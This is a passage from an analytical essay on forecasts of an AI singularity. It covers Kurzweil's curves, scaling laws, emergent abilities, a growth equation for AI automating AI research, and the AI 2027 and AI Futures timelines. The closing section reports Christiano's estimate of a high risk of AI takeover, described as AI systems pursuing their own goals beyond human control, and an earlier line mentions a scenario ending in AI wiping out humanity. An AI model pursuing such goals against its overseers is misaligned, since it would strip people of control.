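Even if the line reaches one second in 2028, it will show only that machines translate as well as the best professionals in a few languages. Translated has used "singularity" both for this and for something much larger. Its press release *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI* defined "the singularity in translation" by the time professionals spend on corrections. Another version of the announcement defined the singularity in AI as the time when AI will equal human intelligence (Translated, 2022).

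Translated's *The march towards AI singularity and why it matters* connects the two by calling translation "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could translate properly only if it understood the world well enough to do everything else. The idea has some merit. To put "The piano won't go through the door because it is too narrow" into French, a translator must know that "it" means the door, because "piano" is masculine and "porte" is feminine. That takes some understanding of pianos and doors, and other sentences require knowledge of law or medicine, or a sense of humor.

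But Translated's own product, Lara 3, is evidence against the connection between translation quality and general intelligence. The company trained it exclusively for translation and says it translates better than general models that can also write software and prove theorems. If that is right, a machine can surpass more general systems at translation without matching them at anything else. Translated could answer that Lara 3 hasn't fully solved translation and that the last few percent will require general intelligence. In that case, we can infer little from progress so far about how far away general intelligence is, because the hard part is still to come.

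Trombetti also makes the more modest argument that machine translation is a good predictor of what comes next in AI. He has one excellent example in the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. TNW notes that researchers applied it to translation before OpenAI used it in its GPT systems. So translation can be an early sign of progress elsewhere in AI without being a test for AGI.

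A singularity in Kurzweil's or Good's sense also involves acceleration, but time to edit fell by about the same amount every year. Translated suggests that each step toward human quality needs exponentially more resources than the last, and that the line stayed straight because computing, data and the efficiency of algorithms were all growing exponentially. An intelligence explosion requires improvements to make the next ones easier or faster, whereas in that account returns diminished, and exponential growth in resources was only just enough to keep progress steady.

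### Whether the curves keep going

The most common objection to Kurzweil's curves is that growth in nature eventually slows down. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of food, and their number then levels off in an S-curve. The usual formula is C = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k the early growth rate and t₀ the date at which growth is halfway to the ceiling. Far below L, the S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. In a 2002 paper, Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, fitted both kinds of curve to thirteen lists of milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology. He preferred the S-curve, on which the rate of change had already peaked.

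Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but replies that when one levels off, another takes over. As engineers reached the limits of how far they could shrink vacuum tubes, transistors replaced them, and computing per dollar kept rising. Earlier transitions like this one are evidence that a limit on one technology need not stop the overall trend. They don't guarantee that a successor will be ready on time, and Modis can answer that the series as a whole must also have a limit.

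Kurzweil agrees that physics sets a ceiling on computing, so the dispute is over how high it is. An S-curve reaches a threshold T later than the exponential it first resembles, and the delay is log₂(L/(L − T)) doubling times, where L is the ceiling. If the ceiling is ten times the threshold, the delay is only 0.15 of a doubling time. If it is twice the threshold, the delay is exactly one doubling time. If it is 1% above the threshold, the delay is nearly seven doubling times, and if it is below, the curve never reaches the threshold. To refute the 2029 date with an S-curve, a critic therefore has to show that computing will level off below or very near the amount that human-level AI requires.

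The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that an exponential has no "knee". He is right, but the objection doesn't affect Kurzweil's date of 2029, which is based on a comparison with the brain. It has more force against 2045, because nothing happens to the curve in that year. Kurzweil chose the threshold of a billion times the power of all human brains. Had he chosen a thousand times, at one doubling every nine months, the date would have been 15 years earlier, in about 2030, and he would have predicted a singularity within the decade.

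Critics have also attacked Kurzweil's chart of major events in evolution and technology, from the first cells to the personal computer. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line that runs down toward the present. When critics said he had picked events to fit the line, he plotted 15 lists from other sources, including Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and found the same pattern.

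That is a good answer to the charge that he selected the events himself, but it does little to address the suspicion that everyone selects them in the same way. People remember the recent past in more detail, so a typical list might include events from a million, 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 years ago. On such a list, the gap to the next event is always 90% of the event's age, and the points form a perfect straight line even if history never accelerated. Kevin Kelly made the related objection in 2006 that a chart of this kind appears to converge on the date it is drawn, whenever that is. If lists compiled in 1900 showed the same rush of events toward 1900, that would suggest the pattern comes from the people writing the lists. Kurzweil's two dates could still hold, because he calculates them from the price of computing, but he would lose his evidence that the acceleration is a general law of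 evolution.

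## The argument that generative AI is a prelude to the singularity

Kurzweil and Translated each measured a trend and extrapolated it. Many other people who expect a singularity base their argument on generative AI itself, which they see as an early sign of it. In a 2023 essay for VentureBeat, Gary Grossman, an executive at the public relations firm Edelman, suggested that generative AI could be a foreshock, an earthquake that precedes a larger one nearby, of "the coming AI singularity".

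He hedged the suggestion, writing that the next great shock might come "within the next couple of decades" and that AI "may never" achieve the singularity. He also thought Vinge's prediction of superhuman AI by about 2030 was increasingly likely to prove the closest. He used "singularity" in two senses, for AI that surpasses human intelligence and for AI that improves itself until progress outruns human understanding.

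Axios' *The singularity is here, again* (2023) raised an obvious objection to dating any of this: experts who can't tell where AI will be next month can't credibly map a route to the singularity. Grossman didn't offer a route. He listed recent successes, including a system that predicts how proteins fold and another that beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy, but he didn't explain how they would lead to machines that improve themselves. To get from ChatGPT to a singularity, the argument needs four premises:

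1. Training a model to predict data gives it general abilities.
2. These abilities grow predictably with computing power, data and later training for reasoning.
3. Systems that write code and run experiments can do AI research.
4. Such research makes better AI systems.

If all four are true, the loop that Good described is running, although it could still die out.

### General abilities from prediction

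A program trained to guess the next word may need other abilities to do it well. The next word after "347 + 285 =" is the answer to a sum, and the last line of a detective story may name the murderer. A model can't predict all such text well from memory alone. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes language as a natural domain for studying AI because people can express most reasoning tasks in it. The paper also reports that models which improved on their training text improved about as much on books and Wikipedia, though their predictions there were worse by a roughly constant amount. This supports the first premise only modestly, because predicting an encyclopedia is still predicting text.

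*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) presents better evidence. In its examples, a model sees a few solved problems in its prompt and then solves a new one without further training. Large models could add three-digit numbers, unscramble words and answer questions in Persian this way, although their developers hadn't explicitly included these tasks in the training.

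The most famous claim of generality came in March 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and his collaborators at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, based on experiments with an early version of GPT-4. In an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck said he had been unimpressed by GPT-4's answers to mathematical puzzles, because the answers might be somewhere on the internet. He then asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams, and its code produced a crude but recognizable unicorn with a horn, legs and tail. Bubeck was sure that nobody had posted a unicorn in TikZ online, and he said further experiments confirmed that GPT-4 had drawn it unaided.

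His team also gave GPT-4 mock interviews for programming jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta. It passed them all, and outscored every human user of the website that hosted the test on the Amazon one. Bubeck warned against concluding that Amazon could hire it, because an interviewer assumes that a candidate will remember tomorrow what they did today, and GPT-4 wouldn't. Bostrom made the same criticism of its successors three years later.

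The team set aside the standard benchmarks because they were too easy for GPT-4 and because its training data might have included the answers. Google had hidden a code in its BIG-Bench suite of tests so that researchers could detect this, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck instead asked creative questions that nobody could look up, but the answers were hard to score. He also reported failures, including one in which he gave GPT-4 a piece of arithmetic and asked which single digit to change to get a different result. It picked a digit almost at random and then produced a justification for the wrong answer.

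Gary Marcus replied in Communications of the ACM that the claim was silly because it was vague enough to cover a pocket calculator. His more serious objection was that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data, so outside scientists couldn't test whether GPT-4 was generalizing or remembering. He was right, and readers had to take Bubeck's word that the unicorn was new. Marcus also thought GPT-4's strengths and weaknesses were "qualitatively the same as before", which is a fair objection to calling it early AGI. But the first premise requires only that prediction produce a wide range of abilities that go beyond copying, which is less than AGI.

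Bubeck said that proving theorems people don't know how to prove would be an unambiguous test. GPT-4 couldn't do it, and he considered it plausible, but not certain, that later systems would. They since have, for example in the 2026 proof of an old conjecture about quantum computing. If nobody had written such a proof before, it can't have been in the training data. Results like this one, and scores on unpublished problems, have replaced GPT-4's unicorn drawings as evidence of generality. But they don't show that prediction alone is enough to produce it, because developers now also train models extensively for reasoning.

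### Predictable growth

Kaplan and colleagues measured how a model's errors in prediction shrink as it grows. Their measure, the loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the fragment of text that actually came next. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, on up to 23 billion fragments. When data and computing were plentiful, the loss followed a power law,

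L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and N₀ a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, a reduction of about 5%. The trends in parameters, data and computing held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of bending, although Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that they must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

The same law implies steeply diminishing returns. The exponent for computing is only 0.05, even with the best choice of model size. Ten times as much computing cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. Developers could still plan around these returns because they were reliable.

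Kaplan and colleagues drew the wrong advice from their law. They recommended using ten times the computing to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each round of training adjusts the network. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

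Hoffmann and colleagues tested their correction by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same computing budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. They gave Chinchilla four times as much data. It beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, and its average of 67.5% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, was over seven points higher. They also fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

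where D is the amount of data and the other letters are constants. The two fractions shrink as the model and its data grow, but E doesn't. It represents the unpredictability of language itself, since even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word.

Both papers support the second premise for prediction but don't establish it for abilities. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that the overall loss can fall smoothly while performance on a particular task improves, stalls or gets worse. The two laws also cover only the first stage of training. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite o3, an OpenAI model with extra training for reasoning, which scored 87.7% on PhD-level science questions and surpassed human experts. This single score shows that the extra training works, but it can't show how fast the gains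 grow as developers spend more on it.

Researchers have since tried to explain the laws and to forecast abilities directly. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent for data from how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance and how much a longer context helps in guessing the next word. Their formula closely matched small models they trained on two collections of text. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on the past performance curves of other models, and it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2%, compared with 3.6% for a standard curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an experiment that used 0.01% of the final computing to make results on five benchmarks over 80% predictable. These successes weaken the Axios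 objection for familiar tests, but they don't extend to AI research, for which nobody has a comparable curve.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues thought that some abilities couldn't be forecast. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones wouldn't predict it. For example, according to figures that Berti and colleagues cite, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

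GPT-3 did no better than chance on another test, Word in Context, and its developers suspected that the network's design or the way they had trained it was the cause. Google's PaLM, with over three times as many parameters and no major change of design, later scored above chance. A model's failure at a task therefore gives skeptics only weak evidence that its successors will fail.

Some people took emergence as a reason to expect a singularity, since the next ability to emerge might be doing AI research. But if abilities appear without warning, the second premise is false as stated, and nobody can use a scaling curve to predict when a singularity will happen.

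Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps came from how answers were scored. If a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵, while the expected number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p).

| Chance that each digit is right | Expected wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
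|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The model improves by the same amount in every row, but a researcher who counts only perfect answers sees almost no improvement and then a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, they found gradual improvement instead of a jump. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. They produced similar "emergence" in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

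Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility and considered it at best an incomplete explanation. Partial credit also has problems. Berti and colleagues point out that if the right answer is 9724, a model that answers 2724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

Later experiments found that some jumps remain even when performance is measured with smoother scores. Berti and colleagues describe work by Du and others, who trained models of three sizes and found that several abilities appeared once the loss fell below a threshold, regardless of model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the definition that Du and others then proposed, which defines emergence by lower loss instead of larger size. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports abrupt switches in how a model generalizes during training, visible even in the probabilities it assigns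 to right and wrong answers.

Berti and colleagues review two other studies that found different patterns. Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models and found gradual curves on all twelve benchmarks they examined. Zhao and others trained hundreds of small models at each size, identical except for their random starting numbers. Near the critical size, some runs succeeded, others failed, and few landed in between. The findings are compatible because the share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. Capability across the industry could therefore grow steadily even while individual models jump in ability.

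The argument has since moved away from scores. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, whose position Berti and colleagues adopt, hold that no performance curve can show whether an ability is emergent, and that researchers would have to find a new mechanism inside the network that explains it. This is a reasonable standard for a scientific concept, but forecasters care mostly about when the ability appears.

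### From writing code to improving AI

The early papers contain little evidence that AI can do AI research. GPT-4's mock interviews come closest, but they tested only part of the job. An interviewer supplies a well-defined problem with a known solution, whereas a researcher has to decide which problem is worth a month of computing and whether a disappointing result comes from a bad idea or broken code. The evidence for the third premise now comes mainly from the laboratories' own work, such as the growth in code that Clark reported.

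The arithmetic behind the supposed mirage also applies to automated research. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of such projects, and one that is right 99.9% of the time completes 90%. Mistakes do less damage in real projects because researchers notice and fix them. But a smooth improvement in reliability could still make automated research useful suddenly, because partly correct work is of little use to a laboratory that needs finished projects.

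Chinchilla is a good example of the fourth premise, although people did the research. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a better model than Gopher without using more computation, purely by learning how to allocate it. Chinchilla also needed less computation to run. If AI systems could make discoveries like that one, they would improve their successors even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

The same case suggests two limits. Hoffmann and colleagues had to train over 400 models to make the discovery, so a machine that thought a thousand times faster would still have had to wait for the experiments. The correction can also be made only once. After developers know the right balance of data and parameters, the next gain has to come from somewhere else.

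### A cause or only a sign

"Prelude" can mean that generative AI will help bring about the singularity, or only that its arrival is a sign that a singularity is near. The four premises use the first meaning, since they describe present models, or their direct descendants, doing the research that produces the next ones.

Generative AI could also be a weaker kind of cause, by paying for data centers that some other kind of AI later uses. Or it could be only a sign that the singularity is coming, without helping to bring it about. Its success might show, for example, that computing is now cheap enough for machines to match the brain, in which case another method would soon do so even if language models never did. Goertzel's doubts about language models put him close to this position.

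An effective worldwide ban on further work on generative models would distinguish the two versions of the argument. If the models are a cause of the singularity, the ban would delay or prevent it. If they are only a sign, the ban would have no effect on it, just as breaking a barometer doesn't prevent a storm. An unexpected technical plateau would weaken both versions, because it would also make the models weaker evidence that a singularity is coming.

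Seismologists have a similar dispute about real foreshocks. In *Foreshocks Are Not Predictive of Future Earthquake Size*, Page, Felzer and Michael (2014) describe a standard model in which an earthquake triggers others, and occasionally one of them is larger than the first. In the rival model, a slow slip along the fault prepares the large earthquake and also sets off small ones, which are signs of the large earthquake but don't cause it. They found that the data fit the standard model, in which an earthquake can cause a larger one but its size doesn't help predict how large. Someone who accepts Grossman's comparison should be equally careful about inferring a huge second shock from the size of the first.

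### What a sign is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should change a probability. Let S be a singularity in Good's sense within ten years, and let E be the existence of generative AI as capable as today's. Then

P(S given E) = P(E given S) × P(S) / [P(E given S) × P(S) + P(E given not S) × P(not S)].

Suppose someone gave S a 10% chance before considering E, and thinks E has a 90% chance of appearing if S is true. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 100 are heading for a singularity, and 90 of those have generative AI like ours. The chance of S given E depends on how many of the other 900 worlds also have generative AI like ours.

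| Chance of E without a singularity near | Worlds with E and a singularity near | Worlds with E and none near | Chance of S after seeing E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| 50% | 90 | 450 | 17% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The numbers are only meant to illustrate the disagreement. Believers and doubters can agree that a world on the verge of a singularity would probably contain something like ChatGPT and its successors, but they disagree about how often such systems would appear in a world where the singularity is far away or never comes. Marcus sees fluent systems with long-standing weaknesses, which is roughly what he would expect without AGI, so they should barely change his estimate of the chance that a singularity is near. Someone who thinks that machines can't write software and prove theorems unless they are close to general intelligence should raise their estimate a lot.

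Surprise at E doesn't by itself make a near singularity more likely, because only the ratio of E's two likelihoods matters. Bubeck recalled that as a PhD student he expected machines to master Go by about 2020 and language perhaps twenty years after that, so he had good reason to be surprised by GPT-4 and to bring his other dates forward. But if E was unlikely in both kinds of world, say 9% with a singularity near and 5% without, the probability of a near singularity is still 17%.

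People can also easily count the same evidence more than once. In the 17% case, E is 1.8 times as likely if a singularity is near. If a new model breaks ten benchmark records and someone treats each as independent evidence of that strength, the odds rise by a factor of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, and the probability rises from 10% to 97.5%. Since one improvement in the model could explain all ten records, together they may justify little more of an increase than one record would.

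Seismologists can avoid most of this guesswork because they have records of a great many earthquakes. About 5% of earthquakes are followed by a larger one nearby within a week, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) in *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock* (2024). Yet about half of California's biggest earthquakes had foreshocks, according to the American Geosciences Institute's *Geoscience FAQ*. Live Science's *Most of California's Big Earthquakes Are Preceded by Ghostly 'Foreshocks'* reports that researchers who looked for much fainter tremors found them before most large earthquakes, but that the vast majority of the tiny earthquakes they detected were not followed by a large one.

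The USGS explains that seismologists, too, can identify an earthquake as a foreshock only after a larger one has struck the same area.

We have no data on other civilizations that invented generative AI, so the second likelihood has to come from judgment. Predictions made in advance can help check that judgment. If a doubter says in 2026 that no system will do a certain kind of research unless AGI is close, and a system does it in 2027, the doubter has already admitted that their view made the result unlikely. Bubeck's theorem test in 2023 was close to such a prediction, but he proposed it as a test of intelligence, and skeptics about the singularity never had to accept it.

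## The forecast that AI will automate AI research within a few years

The argument from generative AI explains how an intelligence explosion could start, but it doesn't give a date or show that the loop of AI improving AI would speed up. Forecasters with the most detailed short timelines try to do both by estimating when AI will be able to do AI research without people, then calculating how quickly each improvement would follow the last.

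### The loop as an equation

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much computation it saves. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with half the computation, A doubles. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving A. A simple model borrowed from the economics of growth sets the growth rate of A at

(1/A) dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate. It is probably lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same computers. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find once the easy ones have gone.

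As long as people do the research, R rises only as fast as laboratories can hire researchers and buy computers. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of hardware, R rises with A, because software that needs half as much computation lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, growth accelerates, because the extra effort from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of the next one.

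Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When A doubles, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or 1.52, and the extra difficulty multiplies it by 2^(−0.4), or 0.76. Together they multiply it by 1.15, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.2 months, the third 4.5 and the tenth 1.7. The infinitely many doublings in this series take a total of 6/(1 − 0.87) months, or about 46.

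If the exponents are swapped, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.6, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The second takes 6.9 months and the tenth takes 21 months.

| Doublings of A | Total improvement | Months if λ − β = 0.2 | Months if λ = β | Months if λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 times | 23 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 35 | 60 | 121 |
| 20 | about a million times | 43 | 120 | 605 |
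| Infinitely many | infinite | 46 | never | never |

If λ − β is 0.2, A reaches a mathematical singularity less than four years after the start. If it is −0.2, A never reaches one, though it still improves a thousandfold in ten years. Only a very precise measurement of software quality could tell the two cases apart early on, because the second doubling ends after 11.2 months in the first case and 12.9 months in the second.

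Physical limits would stop the first case short of infinity, because an infinite A would mean training a model with no computation. If a training run takes 10²⁶ operations today, 87 doublings would reduce it to less than one operation, and under the equation all 87 would happen before the 46 months are up. The time needed for experiments would limit progress long before then. The 25th doubling would have to take less than a week, which is impossible if the researchers, human or artificial, need to run an experiment that lasts a week. The equation can't be used to predict when such limits would take effect. If they take effect after five doublings, software ends up 32 times as efficient, and after twenty-five, about 34 million times.

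### From AI 2027 to a model

The best-known forecast based on this loop is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. In one of its endings, AI wipes out humanity. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that Marcus compared the scenario to a Netflix thriller.

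The story's vividness is not evidence for its dates, and the group didn't claim it was. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, pointed out that any specific detail is unlikely. He recalled that the team had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals the AIs adopt in it. The numerical forecasts are in separate appendices.

In the discussion thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the *AI 2027* authors explained that the scenario was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes, the single most likely years, which were around 2027 or 2028. Another participant replied that the authors had found their mode by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, and that this method gives dates that are too early.

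The objection is correct when delays can be much longer than expected but not much shorter. Suppose AI must pass three hurdles one after another, each taking a year on average, with the same chance of passing the current hurdle every day. The most likely day to pass each hurdle is the first, since passing on a later day requires failing on all the days before it. In a scenario that assumes the most likely outcome at each step, AI therefore passes all three almost at once. But the most likely total time is two years, and the median is about two years and eight months.

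The AI Futures Project has since replaced the appendices with a model that it updates every few months. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the December version, and its successors forecast superintelligence and three milestones that should come before it:

- An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
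- A Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work.

The first two definitions are easier to meet than they sound. A company could prefer AI researchers to people working without AI and still get the best results from people and AI working together, so human researchers might remain useful for some time after SAR. The definitions are also hard to check, because no company will ever have to make either choice.

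The original model based its date for the Automated Coder on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives AI models programming tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The forecasters chose a horizon that they thought would be enough for full coding automation and estimated how much effective compute (computing power multiplied by software quality) AI would need to reach it. They then simulated how fast effective compute would grow. As AI gets better at research in the simulation, software improves faster, so AI reaches the threshold sooner.

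Once coding is automated, people still contribute mainly research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Nobody knows the correct values for the simulation's inputs, so the forecasters run it many times with different values. This gives a range of dates, which each forecaster then adjusts by personal judgment.

In the December model, full coding automation arrives three to five years later than in the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The Independent gives the group's new date for superintelligence as 2034. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward. The August update added evidence on AI companies' revenue and on how much faster programmers work with AI, but the AI Futures Project says the update shortened the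 timelines only slightly.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo: end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | All the authors: 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The rows for SAR are not directly comparable with those for the Automated Coder, which should be reached first. The forecast dates changed by more than a year within a few months, which suggests that any single median deserves little trust. They moved both earlier and later, which isn't a fault in itself, since a forecaster who could predict the direction of the next revision should have made it already.

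Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, doesn't share these dates. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In June 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He is most uncertain about what happens when there is far more AI talent than computing power for it to use. He thinks self-improvement could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute" or "go vertical". In the equation, this means he doesn't know whether λ − β is positive.

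### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his median for SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

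These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for one, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments or companies take their advice, SAR could arrive much later, and the delay would not show that the forecast was wrong.

METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. Doubling the rate of progress adds an extra year's worth of progress to each year. If AI is responsible for 80% of that extra progress, it makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use a slightly lower figure, 1.7. That speedup is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*, although *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found progress on the scenario's other measures to be behind schedule.

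Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast also takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In the equation, effort counts only to the power λ, and it includes computing power as well as labor. If λ were 0.5, effort would have to rise by a factor of 2.9 to make progress 1.7 times as fast, and labor would have to rise by more than that if computing power didn't grow with it.

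Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of SAR in six ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI adds to their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point of general capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
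| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can set off an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The six methods agree to within about eighteen months, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because they are far from independent. Most of them rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's data or both, so if AI's contribution at Anthropic is smaller than it seems, several of the dates move later together. The dates from the simple extrapolations could also be too early, because employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them, or too late, because several of the methods ignore the further speed-up that more automation would bring.

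The February date needs particular caution. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. To update the model, Lifland and colleagues discarded all the simulated futures that did not match METR's figure and took the median of the rest. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later, because AI improved more slowly in the remaining simulations.

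This procedure works if the model is basically right and only its settings were wrong. But when a model gave an outcome less than a 4% chance, that outcome is also evidence against the model. If a new training method that the model doesn't represent caused much of the acceleration, the only simulations that match the faster progress would be those in which AI caused it, and in those simulations progress tends to explode soon afterward. The forecasters looked for reasons their model had failed but couldn't reach strong conclusions. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR considered a single breakthrough as the cause and decided that it couldn't explain why the acceleration had lasted so long.

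### Earlier automation and a stronger loop

Faster research today suggests that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, and it may also make an explosion afterward more likely. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the first inference strong and the second moderate. He divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

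Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate increase in capability recently led to a large increase in useful labor. He changed his mind less about the second stage. Some economists expected that a shortage of computing power for experiments would keep extra labor from speeding up research much, and a doubling of the pace is evidence against their view. But the shortage could still slow research later. If the best ideas work only on very large models, artificial researchers will also have to wait for bigger computers. He therefore considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

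The third stage corresponds to β, the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Davidson argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must revise their view of at least one stage. If AI's labor didn't cause the acceleration, each unit of research effort must have produced more than expected, so β may be lower than forecasters thought.

The skeptic can reply that researchers may have found a temporary supply of easy gains. Davidson's own example is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. A few good years from that method wouldn't show that later improvements will be as easy to find. In a revised version of the post, Davidson made his conclusions conditional on taking METR's report at face value, and added that the cause might be better coding tools, better AI research skills or something else.

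### Christiano and Greenblatt

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and later led AI safety work at a US government agency. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but gave three public lectures in a personal capacity in November 2026. In them, he said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thinks most of the risk comes later in that period, but some of it falls within the first six to twelve months.

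A takeover here means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and people can no longer stop them. Unlike SAR, a takeover requires AI to have the wrong goals as well as extraordinary abilities. Christiano thinks a takeover would be about as likely as not if companies developed AI as quickly and easily as they could. He says nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar past events from which to calculate the probability, so his estimate is only an opinion.

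Christiano's forecast of capability is easier to compare with the others. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary, in which Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano spoke of a "reasonable chance" of systems much better than people at almost everything. The one-in-three figure is close to the lowest of the AI Futures estimates for TED-AI before 2028. Patel is more cautious about the date and expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* (2026).

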